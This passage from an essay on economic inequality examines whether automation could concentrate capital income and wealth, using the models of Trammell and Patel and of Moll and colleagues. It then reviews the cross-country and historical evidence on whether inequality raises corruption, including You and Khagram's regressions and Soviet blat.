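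Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove that way out. If the capital share reached 100%, the labour term in the formula would vanish and G would equal the concentration of capital income. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the American income Gini would then rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current Gini for wealth. But the poor mostly own houses, which would gain little from robots, while the rich own shares, so the income Gini could rise further.

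No one has directly measured the Gini coefficient for shares, so Trammell and Patel estimate it from group totals. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of Americans owned 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. The coefficient would be 0.9 if holdings were equal within each group, and it is higher in practice because holdings are surely very unequal within the top 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved and earned at the same rate, and could keep rising if the rich went on saving and earning more. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

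### How automation can raise the return on wealth

In the simplest models of automation, the return on machines eventually falls back to its old level. In the model of Moll and colleagues, it stays permanently higher because fortunes don't last. Heirs spend them, businesses fail, and people who lose everything start again with only their wages. New savers have to keep replacing the lost capital, and they will do so only if the return is high enough to make saving worthwhile. When machines do more of the work, there is more capital to replace, so the return has to be higher.

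In the basic version of the model, the return is

r = ρ + pσα

where ρ is the return at which people would neither build up their wealth nor run it down, p is the share of fortunes lost each year, σ measures how much people dislike changes in their spending over time, and α is the capital share after depreciation. Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5% and σ at 2, so a ten-point rise in α raises the return by 0.9 percentage points.

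Wealth then concentrates even though everyone in the basic model earns the same return and follows the same rule for saving. A fortune that survives grows at a rate of pα a year, and fortunes disappear at a rate of p. The ratio of growth to loss, called the tail index, is therefore α. The higher it is, the larger the share of the top group's wealth and income that belongs to the few people at its very top. The top 0.1% receive about 35% of the income of the top 1% when α is 0.54, and about 45% when it is 0.65.

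Moll and colleagues used a fuller version of the model that includes investment risk, and chose its settings to match the index of 0.54 observed in the United States in 1980. They then raised the capital share from 34.5% to 42.8%, matching its rise in the data by 2014. The model's index eventually rose to 0.65, an increase about 70% to 75% as large as the one other economists have estimated from American records.

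The calculation assumes that automation caused the entire fall in labour's share, so it gives an upper bound on automation's effect. Higher markups or lower taxes on capital would have had the same effect on top fortunes, which is a reason to doubt that automation was responsible. That doubt doesn't weaken premise 2, which is about what happens once the capital share has risen.

A more serious problem is that inequality rises far more slowly in the model than it did in reality. Moll and colleagues suggest this may be because the model doesn't account for some people earning persistently higher returns than others, which Trammell and Patel emphasise, or for changes in asset prices.

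The return on business capital rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Safe assets paid about three points less in 2020 than in 1960, which seems to count against the theory, but the rich own businesses and partly finance them with debt, so low interest rates help them. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 points since the 1980s. The return gap, which measures how far that return exceeds what a growing economy would offer if fortunes were never lost, has risen by 1.5 to 3.5 points, partly because economic growth has slowed. In the model, automation widens the gap by 1.2 points.

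### Who owns the wealth now

The top 1% of U.S. households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, their largest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%, so the top 1% owned more than the bottom 90% combined, who held 31.1%. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% still owned slightly less than the bottom 90%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), which attributes the recent surge mainly to three years of stock market gains. Wealth inequality had been level for several years before the surge.

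The gains are largest at the very top. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) found that the wealth of the top 0.1% more than doubled, from $13.4 trillion at the end of 2019 to nearly $28 trillion in mid-2026, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. The average household in the top 0.1% has about $204 million.

The net worth of the richest 0.1% of US households grew by about $2.6 trillion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*. A separate Federal Reserve series shows that their stocks and mutual funds rose by $2.0 trillion over the same year, 78% of that amount. Osmonbekov attributes the stock market's record highs largely to AI and technology companies. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up 33% of household wealth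 at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000.

However, nobody can tell from these figures whether the richest households own more AI shares than other investors do. Eric Zwick, a University of Chicago economist whom Osmonbekov interviewed, points out that the Federal Reserve assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks.

The effect of AI share prices also differs from the effect in premise 2. A share price is what investors will pay for a company's future profits, so owners can become much richer years before the capital share rises, and they can lose the money if the profits never come. Share prices and the capital share are still connected. A study that Moll and colleagues cite estimates that lasting shifts in income towards capital added 2.1 percentage points to American stock returns after the Second World War.

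Worldwide, the top 10% own three quarters of all wealth and the bottom half own 2%, according to the World Inequality Report 2026's *Executive Summary*. The share held by the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, rose from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6% now. Much of that increase came before the AI boom. The boom may have mattered more in America than elsewhere, since the United States produced 51.4% of the growth in the world's household financial assets in 2025, according to *US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk* (Randall, 2026).

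### New founders, many heirs and falling prices

Zwick doubts that the split within the top 1% is permanent. He notes that some of today's largest companies grew from almost nothing in the last ten years, and their owners and top employees have overtaken people who used to be richer. The Federal Reserve's figures don't show this turnover because they count whoever is in the top group each quarter.

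Turnover among the rich changes who is at the top, not how much the top owns. In Moll and colleagues' model, 4.5% of fortunes disappear every year, yet wealth is still very concentrated. Turnover does keep old fortunes from ending up with all the wealth, which is why Trammell and Patel worry about losing it. They think founders will stop displacing heirs once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because an heir can inherit an AI system.

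Families also divide fortunes. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a tycoon with four children who each have four children, so that each grandchild gets a sixteenth. A fortune would have to grow by about 4.7% a year after spending and taxes to leave four children each as rich as their parent after thirty years. That is hard to achieve now but would be easy if returns rose as much as Alexander expects. He doubts that large families would solve the problem anyway, because some of the rich would have few children.

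Share prices can fall, and wealth gaps have narrowed before. In early 1998, the average household in the top 0.1% had 6.5 times as much wealth as the average household in the rest of the top 1%. The ratio was about 5 after the internet bubble burst, 6.3 by late 2007, and 7.7 in mid-2026. The figures stop there, so they don't include any losses since.

A crash doesn't always help the poor to catch up, though. A family whose only wealth is a $200,000 house with a $180,000 mortgage loses everything if the house falls in value by 10%. After the housing crash of the late 2000s, the bottom half's share of American wealth fell below 1%, from a peak of 4.1% in 1992, and it has only partly recovered. Share prices can also fall without profits falling. Trammell and Patel think full automation might reduce share prices while raising dividends, in which case income inequality would still rise.

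### Spreading ownership

Pensions make workers owners of capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, the richest 0.1% of households hold 1.2% of the money in schemes such as 401(k)s, where the payout depends on investments. Another Federal Reserve series puts the rest of the top 1% at 10.6%. The top 1% therefore hold about 12% of this pension money, compared with about 51% of stocks and mutual funds.

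But pensions are too small to make stock ownership much less concentrated. The figures imply that pension schemes hold about $16 trillion, against roughly $64 trillion in stocks and mutual funds. Including them would lower the top 1%'s share only from 51% to about 43%, even if the schemes held only shares. The top 1%'s 32.5% share of total wealth, which is a record, already includes retirement savings.

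A public fund could do more to limit inequality. IPPR proposes a Citizens' Wealth Fund, new forms of profit sharing, and trusts that hold shares for employees. If a fund owned half of all capital and paid every citizen the same dividend, the concentration of capital income would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and a rising capital share would barely affect the Gini coefficient. Employee ownership would do less as automation advanced, because companies with fewer workers would share their profits among fewer people.

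Companies could also limit what investors receive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits at 100 times their investment, with anything more going to a nonprofit. Alexander considers this about as socially responsible as an AI company can be, but at the end of 2024 OpenAI announced it planned to change the structure.

### Taxing capital

In Moll and colleagues' model, inequality at the top depends on the capital share after tax, so a tax can cancel automation's effect on it. If the capital share rises from 34.5% to 42.8%, a new tax of about 19% on capital income would return the after-tax share to its original level. The government would divide the revenue equally among everyone.

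The model has no foreign countries, but real investors can move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she earns 5% a year and sends all new investment to the other country, it takes around a decade before she has twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax. If full automation raised returns to 100%, it would take less than a year. They therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide progressive tax on capital, and admit that this will be hard.

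In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers. Trammell and Patel think such threats will work less well if a tax haven can grow rich on robots, without many people or much trade.

One proposal is to tax large inheritances more heavily than other wealth. About half of what people leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so a tax on inheritances should discourage saving less than a tax on other wealth. Other proposals are to let small savers pool their money to get the returns that large investors get, or to require the very rich to spend a minimum amount each year, as American law already requires of foundations.

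Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax an idle class of immortal billionaires even if they reject wealth taxes today. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because the government would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage them to work. Both arguments depend on voters still deciding tax policy when wealth is far more concentrated than it is now.

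## Does inequality raise corruption? The cross-country evidence

Premise 3 is that corruption rises as the owners of capital become wealthier relative to everyone else. Most researchers have instead measured income inequality, and have compared unequal countries with equal ones rather than following a country as it becomes more unequal. Their work is still the best evidence on the premise, but both differences affect how well it tests the premise.

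### Why inequality might raise corruption

*A Comparative Study of Inequality and Corruption* (You and Khagram, 2004) lists most of the proposed mechanisms linking inequality to corruption. One is that inequality gives the rich more to protect. Suppose five people earn £10,000, £15,000, £20,000, £25,000 and £130,000, and they vote on a 10% income tax with the proceeds shared equally. The tax raises £20,000, so each person gets £4,000 back. Four of them gain, and the richest loses £9,000. That person would benefit from paying anything up to £9,000 to stop the law, or to have a tax inspector look away. If the total income were the same but the richest earned £55,000, that person would lose only £1,500.

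Inequality also gives the rich more money to spend on influence. It weakens the people who might stop them, because the poor rarely have the means to organise and an unequal country tends to have a small middle class. Poor people also depend more on public services, and where these are scarce they may have to pay a bribe for a hospital bed that should be free. Some also sell their votes for cash or favours.

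Norms against cheating may weaken too. People who believe the rich got rich by cheating feel less guilty about cheating on their own taxes. Once bribery is common, anyone who refuses to pay is at a disadvantage, and children grow up thinking bribery is normal.

Inequality can also raise corruption through the courts. Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer (2002), in *The Injustice of Inequality*, contrast "Robin Hood redistribution", in which the poor take from the rich, with "King John redistribution", in which the rich take from everyone else by bending the law. In their model, people decide whether to invest in a project, then meet in pairs. Either person can seize or wreck the other's project, and the victim can pay to sue. Both sides offer the judge a bribe. A judge who takes a bribe and then rules against the person who paid it risks being exposed by that person, and powerful people can do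 a judge more damage.

The offender wins if

Z_offender − Z_victim > V

where Z is each side's power to hurt the judge and V is how much the judge values ruling correctly. Suppose V is 3. An offender with a power of 10 loses to a victim with a power of 8, but beats a victim with a power of 2. If V were 9, the offender would lose to both. So inequality does little harm where judges are honest. Where they aren't, the strong prey on the weak, the weak stop investing because they expect to lose whatever they build, and the country becomes more unequal still.

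The inequality in this model is in political power, not money. Glaeser and colleagues assume that anyone can borrow enough for a bribe, so wealth matters only if it also gives people the power to harm judges. It is usually safe to assume that it does, but premise 3 has to establish this.

Some of these mechanisms lead to bought laws and others only to everyday bribes, which matter less for premise 4.

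### Comparing 129 countries

You and Khagram believed theirs was the first systematic cross-country statistical study to focus on whether income inequality causes corruption. They compared 129 countries' average Gini coefficients for income from 1971 to 1996 with their average scores on the World Bank's Control of Corruption index from 1996 to 2002. They averaged over many years because inequality data contain many errors and inequality probably affects corruption slowly.

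More unequal countries were more corrupt, with a correlation of 0.39, but they were also poorer. When You and Khagram accounted for income per person, the link between inequality and corruption shrank to 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. It grew again when they accounted for democracy (0.13) or a socialist legal system (0.23). The former socialist countries were fairly equal and fairly corrupt, which had hidden the pattern among the others.

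You and Khagram then added trade, religion, ethnic divisions, natural resources, federalism and other legal traditions to the regression. With these included, a country whose Gini coefficient was one standard deviation lower (0.11, say 0.34 instead of 0.45) had about a quarter of a standard deviation less corruption (0.23 to 0.25). This is a moderate effect, about half the size of the effect of income per person in the same kind of regression.

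A regression like this doesn't show whether inequality causes corruption or corruption causes inequality, so You and Khagram used an instrumental variable, the number of people aged 40 to 59 as a share of everyone aged 15 to 69. People tend to earn the most at those ages. When there are many of them, they compete for senior jobs, which holds down the highest wages and makes incomes more equal. The number of babies born half a century ago shouldn't affect corruption today except through inequality.

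With this instrument, You and Khagram found that a one-standard-deviation fall in inequality reduced corruption by 0.63 or 0.73 of a standard deviation, depending on how they handled missing data. They summarise this as about two thirds. The estimates vary a lot with the corruption measure, as the table shows. Each number in the table is the fall in corruption, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation fall in inequality.

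| Corruption measure | Ordinary regression | With the age instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Control of Corruption, 129 countries | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Control of Corruption, only the 91 countries that also have a Corruption Perceptions Index score | not reported | 0.38 |
| Corruption Perceptions Index | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| International Country Risk Guide | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The ordinary least squares estimates hardly change from one measure to the next. The instrumental-variable estimates range from 0.26 to 0.73, and much of the highest figure comes from including countries that the Corruption Perceptions Index leaves out.

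### Is the instrument valid?

The instrument predicts inequality well, with a correlation of −0.72. But age structure must also affect corruption only through inequality, which is a harder condition to meet, and I doubt it holds. The middle-aged share is large in countries where families became small decades ago, and those are mostly the countries that became rich, literate and well governed early. You and Khagram acknowledge that the share is correlated with income and political rights, and they control for both.

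You and Khagram's analysis doesn't control for schooling. In the United States, Glaeser and Saks (2006), in *Corruption in America*, found that more educated states have less corruption, even when they used the strength of the Congregationalist church in 1890 as an instrument for schooling today. If education also reduces corruption across countries, You and Khagram's estimate of equality's effect would include some of education's effect.

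The instrumental estimate is also doubtful because of its size, about three times the ordinary estimate on the full set of countries. Reverse causation can't easily explain the gap, because if corruption also raised inequality, the ordinary estimate would be too high. You and Khagram blame errors in the inequality data, which push ordinary estimates towards zero. For errors to explain the whole gap, about two thirds of the differences in measured inequality that remain after the controls would have to be noise. That's possible, since the controls remove many of the real differences, but You and Khagram averaged 25 years of data to get rid of noise. An effect of age structure on corruption that doesn't run through inequality would explain the gap just as well.

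Jong-sung You and Sanjeev Khagram found that middle-aged people disapprove of bribery about as much as everyone else, which rules out one way age structure could affect corruption other than through inequality. They also added instruments for income and trade, including distance from the equator and the prevalence of malaria, and tested whether the instruments agreed with one another. The instruments did agree, but You and Khagram note that instruments can pass this test when they are all wrong in the same way. That could easily be the case here, because age structure, latitude and malaria all separate rich temperate countries from poor tropical ones.

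For these reasons the quarter is a safer number than the two thirds, even though it comes from the method that can't establish cause.

### Why democracies might be worse

You and Khagram found that inequality had a larger effect on corruption in democracies. Inequality one standard deviation lower was associated with corruption 0.24 standard deviations lower in a country halfway up the scale of political rights, and 0.49 lower in the freest countries. The same formula gives an effect of roughly zero in the least free countries.

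Their explanation is that in a dictatorship, the rich can rely on the police instead of bribes to keep the poor from demanding a share. In a democracy, the poor can vote for higher taxes, so the rich have to buy politicians or voters.

Glaeser and colleagues' model suggests nearly the opposite, since inequality should do the most damage where judges are easiest to buy, and those are rarely the freest countries. Their cross-country evidence doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns economic growth, which inequality slows more where the rule of law is weak. Both claims could be true if inequality corrupts legislatures in democracies and courts elsewhere, but a corruption score that combines courts, legislatures and everything else can't show whether this happens.

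You and Khagram also found no significant effect among low-income countries, with or without the instrument. That may be because few of those countries were democratic. When they let the effect vary with both income and democracy, only democracy made a significant difference.

### What the corruption scores measure

The Control of Corruption index combines as many as 31 surveys and expert assessments. Some cover how often firms make extra payments to get things done, and others cover corruption at the top of government. The World Bank gives more weight to sources that agree with the rest, so an accurate source gets little weight if it disagrees with the others.

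These scores agree with what ordinary people think. They have a correlation of about 0.85 with residents' answers when asked how many of their officials were corrupt, according to You and Khagram. *Corruption, Judicial Accountability and Inequality* (Berggren and Bjørnskov, 2020) reports that critics object that the scores treat large countries unfairly and contain selection bias, while defenders reply that different measures pick up the same thing. Berggren and Bjørnskov side with the defenders, partly because another study found that people who had experienced more corruption also perceived more.

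The International Country Risk Guide is harder to defend than the other two measures. It rates the political risk that corruption creates, so a country where people tolerate bribery can get a good score. Policardo and Sánchez Carrera (2018) rejected it for that reason in *Corruption causes inequality, or is it the other way around?*

Random errors in the scores would matter less than a bias connected with inequality. If experts expect unequal countries to be corrupt, or if people in unequal countries think everything is rigged, the scores would be worse in those countries even if officials took no more bribes there. Surveys of people's own experience help check for this bias. In *The Implications of Inequality for Corruption*, Hlasny (2020) plotted inequality against both kinds of measure. He found no clear relationship with perceived corruption, but people in more unequal countries were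 more likely to say that someone had asked them for a bribe. This suggests that the link is at least partly real, although his chart doesn't adjust for income, and rich, equal countries with few bribes partly create the pattern.

A single score also hides which type of corruption a country has. Hajnal, Bartha and Martin (2025), in *Varieties of Corruption?*, argue that one-number indexes miss important differences between types. You and Khagram concede that their data can't be used to test whether inequality affects some kinds of corruption and not others. Even a perfect result from them would therefore not show whether inequality increases legislative capture or only the bribes people pay for things like driving licences.

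### The route through trust

The political scientist Eric Uslaner believes that inequality causes corruption, but he reports only a weak correlation between them across countries. He argues in *Corruption and Inequality* that the effect is indirect, because inequality makes people distrust anyone outside their own group, and that distrust makes corruption easier. Corruption then makes inequality worse, in a cycle he calls the inequality trap.

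Uslaner says people in unequal societies come to see the system as stacked against them and depend on local bosses who hand out jobs and favours. They don't approve of the bosses' corruption but see it as necessary for survival. In a 1999 survey, 52% of people in nine formerly communist countries said you had to be corrupt to get to the top, compared with 28% in 18 other countries, most of them Western democracies.

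Using surveys from Romania and Africa, Uslaner found that corruption among the powerful reduces people's trust in one another. Small bribes to a doctor or a traffic officer, which don't make anyone rich, do not have this effect.

Uslaner estimated the links together in a six-equation model. He found that the type of electoral system, federalism, a free press and officials' pay had little effect on corruption. Changes in countries' level of democracy between 1980 and 2004 had essentially no correlation with changes in their corruption. The one institution with a large effect was a legal system that treats people of different incomes equally, which fits Glaeser and colleagues' account of the courts.

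You and Khagram also present survey evidence on norms from more than 36,000 people in 31 countries. People in more unequal countries were more willing to excuse bribe-taking and tax evasion, and more likely to say that a few big interests ran the country. The effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.15 of a standard deviation. They are also less certain than they look, because You and Khagram seem to have calculated the margins of error as if each respondent were separate evidence about inequality, when there were only 31 levels of inequality to compare.

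Hlasny considers this line of research somewhat circular. People who distrust others and think society is unfair will naturally say that corruption is common, so a correlation between distrust and perceived corruption may only reflect the same underlying attitude. Uslaner's evidence also comes mostly from comparing countries at one point in time. He stresses that trust, inequality and corruption barely change over decades, which fits his idea of a trap but makes it hard to show which of them started it. He names Singapore, Hong Kong and Botswana as places that have escaped the trap.

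### Studies that found little

You and Khagram describe two earlier studies in which income and culture explained corruption and inequality had no significant additional effect. Bryan Husted (1999) compared 36 countries using the share of income going to the top 10%, and Martin Paldam (2002) compared 85 to 100 countries using Gini coefficients.

You and Khagram reply that both men used a single year of data, so errors in the figures could have hidden a real effect. When they used the Corruption Perceptions Index for 1998 and other data from 1995, their own estimate was also close to zero (0.03). With averages over many years, it rose to 0.11 and became statistically significant. The reply is fair, especially to Husted, whose sample was small. But even with averaged inequality data, You and Khagram found no significant effect on the 1998 index, and their main result appears only when they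 control for democracy or socialist law. It isn't surprising that the early studies missed an effect of this size.

American data avoid some of the problems with foreign opinion surveys. The US states share the same federal law, and convictions record the outcomes of cases rather than people's impressions. Glaeser and Saks counted federal corruption convictions in each state and report that corruption is correlated with income inequality, though an earlier version of their paper, *Corruption in America*, called the correlation weak. Corruption was more clearly linked to schooling, and states with larger governments were no more corrupt.

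Conviction rates also depend on how hard prosecutors look for corruption, but they seem to capture something lasting about places. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a correlation of 0.88 between places' conviction rates in 2004–2013 and in 2014–2023. It also found that convictions fell in most places over those two decades. Meanwhile, the wealth share of the richest 1% of Americans has reached a record, so recent American history does not obviously support premise 3, unless convictions fell because prosecutors became less active or the law became harder to use.

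### From unequal countries to rising inequality

The argument about automation concerns countries that become more unequal, but in You and Khagram's inequality data, 91.3% of the variation is between countries and only 2.1% is change within countries over time. Their study therefore shows, at best, that countries with long-standing inequality are more corrupt than countries that have long been equal. Brazil and Denmark also differ in their history, their schools and much else, and nobody can control for all of it. If Denmark's Gini coefficient rose to Brazil's level over twenty years, corruption might not rise to match, because Denmark would still have its own courts, newspapers and habits.

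In the extreme case based on IPPR's estimate, where few people own capital, automation would raise the British Gini coefficient by about 0.09. If the cross-country pattern applied to this rise, Britain's Control of Corruption score would fall by about 0.2 points on You and Khagram's ordinary estimate and by 0.6 on their instrumental estimate. Scores in the 129 countries range from −1.2 to 2.4, so even the larger fall would leave a very clean country fairly clean.

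Policardo and Sánchez Carrera studied how inequality and perceived corruption changed in 50 countries between 1995 and 2015. They first ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one variable help to predict another. With all the countries pooled, past inequality helped to predict perceived corruption, but past corruption didn't help to predict inequality. When they let the relationship differ between countries, inequality helped to predict corruption in at least some countries, and corruption helped to predict inequality in at least some, though the test doesn't identify which ones. An earlier study they cite, of American states from 1980 to 2004, found that causation ran both ways.

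Next they estimated how much corruption changes when inequality does. A rise of ten points in the Gini coefficient, such as from 30 to 40 on a scale of 100, went with a fall of three points on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which runs from 0 (most corrupt) to 100. The fall in the same year is 0.14 of a standard deviation. Because corruption scores persist from one year to the next, the effect would build up to nearly 0.2, close to You and Khagram's ordinary estimate. Corruption had no significant effect on inequality.

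This is the best support for premise 3 as it applies to rising inequality. But Policardo and Sánchez Carrera matched corruption with inequality in the same year and used instruments only for the previous year's corruption score, so a recession that widened income gaps and worsened opinions of officials would look like inequality causing corruption. Their sample also leaves out the United States, Germany and all of Africa, because they kept only countries with at least ten years of data on both measures.

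Hlasny and Kalinowski (2025), in *The institutional dimension of the inequality–corruption nexus*, found that the effect of rising inequality on corruption depends on the type of economy. Corruption tended to rise strongly with inequality in coordinated market economies such as Germany and in the state-led economies of East Asia. The relationship was weak in resource-poor developing countries and had no clear direction in resource-exporting ones. In liberal market economies such as the United States and Britain, corruption tended to fall as inequality rose.

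One possible explanation, from Hlasny's earlier paper, is that economic power turns into political power more easily in societies that run on networks and long relationships than in those where people mostly deal with strangers through contracts. Another is that the rich in liberal market economies influence laws by legal means, which corruption scores largely miss.

If the 2025 result holds, it weakens premise 3 in the country where the argument has the most defenders. But I wouldn't put much weight on the direction of the relationship in individual groups, partly because the liberal group contains only a handful of English-speaking countries. The 2020 paper also compared yearly changes in corruption with ten-year changes in inequality, and there Hlasny found that corruption fell as inequality rose in coordinated economies too, the reverse of the 2025 finding. For all countries together,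 a ten-point rise in the Gini coefficient predicted a tiny improvement in the corruption score, 0.017 points a year, which was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for lasting differences between countries.

Studies of change within countries discard the 91% of the variation that lies between countries, and You and Khagram suspect that a good part of the rest is measurement error. If inequality raises corruption by eroding trust over generations, a study covering twenty years would probably miss the effect. The mixed results are therefore stronger evidence against a quick effect than against a slow one.

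Glaeser and Goldin (2004), in *Corruption and Reform*, measured corruption in the United States from 1815 to 1975 by counting words in a large number of newspapers. Uslaner combined their series with inequality data and found that inequality explains 45% of the variation in corruption between 1916 and 1974. The match is close, but two series that change slowly can match by chance.

The earlier decades fit less well. Glaeser and Goldin found that corruption fell substantially between 1870 and 1920, especially from the late 1870s to the mid-1880s and again in the 1910s. Yet Glaeser and colleagues describe 1865 to 1900 as the period when industrialisation created large inequalities of wealth and undermined the legal system. They say these abuses led the public to demand reform, which came in the Progressive Era of the early 20th century. This could explain the fall in the 1910s, but not the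 earlier fall, when the great fortunes were still growing.

### Does corruption cause the inequality?

Corruption might make countries unequal instead. Officials can sell tax exemptions to the rich, and the money they steal can't pay for schools. You and Khagram found that countries with one standard deviation less corruption had 0.44 standard deviations less inequality, or 0.31 when they measured corruption with the Corruption Perceptions Index. They call this result inconclusive because they couldn't find a good instrument for corruption, but they suspect that corruption and inequality make each other worse.

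If they're right, part of the link in ordinary comparisons comes from corruption raising inequality, the reverse of premise 3, and the estimate of a quarter of a standard deviation is too high. But two large recent studies cast doubt on whether corruption raises inequality. Hartwig and Sturm (2025), in *Revisiting the impact of corruption on income inequality worldwide*, used data on up to 150 countries, mostly going back to 1980. They ran an extreme bounds analysis, which repeats a regression with many sets of controls to see whether a result holds. Corruption had no clear tendency to increase inequality and may even have reduced it. Unemployment, the age of the population and the size of the financial sector were more consistently linked to inequality.

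Berggren and Bjørnskov used data on 145 countries from 1960 to 2014 and found that more corruption was associated with less inequality of both income and consumption. One explanation is that bribery can help poor people get around rules that hurt them. In the early 1970s, Brazil and Chile imposed similar price controls. The controls badly hurt the poor only in Chile, where officials, unlike those in Brazil, didn't take bribes to ignore them. Smuggling past a corrupt customs post can also make ordinary goods cheaper.

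To get closer to a causal estimate, Berggren and Bjørnskov assumed that corrupt networks take time to become established after a coup or a new constitution, so an effect that grows while institutions stay stable is more likely to come from corruption. They found such growth for consumption but not reliably for income. In democracies with about ten years of stability, one standard deviation more corruption went with a 7 to 8% larger share of consumption for the poorest fifth, for example about 5.4% instead of 5%. The method assumes that the distribution of consumption doesn't affect how long institutions last, which is debatable because inequality often features in accounts of revolutions.

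Berggren and Bjørnskov also found that the link between more corruption and less inequality was strongest in democracies, where You and Khagram had found the strongest link between more corruption and more inequality. The results probably conflict because You and Khagram compared different countries, while Berggren and Bjørnskov studied changes within countries. A country can be both more unequal and more corrupt than its neighbour for historical reasons, even if a further rise in its corruption would slightly help its poor.

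*The corruption and income inequality puzzle* also tries to reconcile the findings. It reports that less corruption goes with less inequality worldwide, and that less corruption goes with more inequality only in developing countries, because political power there is unevenly distributed.

These studies all concern income or consumption, but premise 3 is about wealth, which Ivanov (2026) studied in *Political power and wealth distribution*. He identified 54 cases in which a country's Control of Corruption score improved by more than a standard deviation within five years and the improvement lasted at least five more. Ten years after these reforms, the richest 1% held a share of wealth about two percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, and the bottom half held a share 0.4 points higher. On average, the top 1% in his data own about 30% of their country's wealth.

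Ivanov's main example is Georgia. After the Rose Revolution of 2003, the new government dismissed the entire traffic police force and broke up monopolies that well-connected businesspeople held in energy, telecommunications and imports. The share of firms that reported paying bribes fell from over 60% to under 10% in five years. The richest 1%'s share of wealth stayed at a little under 23%, while it rose to about 23.5% in a weighted combination of similar countries without reforms. That difference is small for one of the largest clean-ups on record. When Ivanov used a different corruption index to identify reforms, he found only 27 of them. The results held up for the poorer groups but less clearly for the top.

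Ivanov's explanation is that corruption protects established fortunes, because officials reserve loans, contracts and secure property titles for people with connections. If so, countries with very concentrated wealth would tend to be corrupt even if concentrated wealth did not cause corruption. Researchers will have to rule this out before they can test premise 3 with wealth data.

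## Corruption without inequality, and inequality without corruption

The Soviet Union had no billionaires, stock market or private land ownership, yet its citizens bribed shopkeepers and some of its officials paid for their posts. It is a good counterexample to the idea that corruption needs inequality, because the system that kept incomes close together also gave people reasons to pay bribes.

### Shortages and favours in the Soviet Union

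Soviet planners kept the official prices of most goods low, so people wanted to buy more than the shops had. Henderson, McNab and Rózsás (2005), in *The Hidden Inequality in Socialism*, quote an American journalist who reported in the 1970s that Soviet women typically queued for two hours a day, seven days a week. With goods this scarce, shop workers could influence who got them.

*Blat* was the Russian word for using personal contacts to get around the queue for goods and services that the state rationed. Ledeneva (1998) was the first full study of it. Alena Ledeneva later explained how blat worked in a lecture, *Economies of favors or corrupt societies?* (Baltic Worlds, 2014).

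Suppose a shop manager receives 20 kilos of good sausage and keeps five under the counter for friends. One friend works at a clinic and later finds a bed for the manager's mother. Nobody pays cash, and both can think of themselves as generous. But the sausage and the bed belong to the public, and only 15 kilos are left for the people in the queue. Ledeneva distinguishes friendship from blat by whose resources are used to help. She adds that each gatekeeper who held goods back made the shortage worse, which made contacts even more valuable.

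Factories had the same problem and relied on "pushers" who got supplies informally. The state couldn't enforce all its own rules, so it tolerated much of the rule-breaking. For example, workers often left their jobs during the day to queue, and the authorities punished them only in occasional campaigns.

Blat is a borderline case of corruption, since the private gain is a favour that may come years later or never. But Soviet officials also took large sums of money. *Profits from Power* (1988), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, quotes a report that the job of district Party leader in Georgia and Azerbaijan had cost 150,000 to 200,000 roubles, or 66 to 88 years of the average wage in the mid-1980s (roughly 190 roubles a month). The job of trade minister, who controlled all the retail shops, cost 250,000.

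The economists Shleifer and Vishny argue in *Pervasive Shortages Under Socialism* that officials created shortages on purpose to collect bribes. Suppose a ministry can make 100 coats and sell them all at the official price of 50 roubles. The 5,000 roubles go to the state. If it makes only 60 coats, and 60 people would pay at least 80 roubles for one, officials can charge each buyer a 30-rouble bribe on top of the official price and keep 1,800 roubles.

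Harrison and Kim, in *Plan, Siphoning, and Corruption in the Soviet Command Economy*, reply that the Soviet archives don't support this. They find that managers who obtained resources corruptly could use them to produce more and meet their targets more honestly. The shortages may therefore have been an unintended result of bad planning, but whoever controlled the scarce goods could still charge for them.

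### Equal and corrupt today

Several former Soviet republics still combine low measured inequality with high corruption. The table pairs six of them with countries that have almost the same Gini coefficient. The corruption scores come from Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), where a higher score means less corruption and the average is 42. The Gini coefficients are World Bank estimates, and most are from *Gini index (World Bank estimate)* in the European Society of Cardiology's ESC Atlas. Belarus's is from CEIC's *Belarus Social*, and Kyrgyzstan's is from FRED's *GINI Index for the Kyrgyz Republic*.

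| Former Soviet republic | Gini (year) | Corruption score | Country with a similar Gini | Gini (year) | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 0.244 (2020) | 31 | Slovenia | 0.247 (2023) | 58 |
| Ukraine | 0.256 (2020) | 36 | Netherlands | 0.257 (2021) | 78 |
| Azerbaijan | 0.266 (2005) | 30 | Norway | 0.265 (2023) | 81 |
| Moldova | 0.268 (2023) | 42 | Belgium | 0.268 (2023) | 69 |
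| Kyrgyzstan | 0.275 (2024) | 26 | Finland | 0.274 (2023) | 88 |
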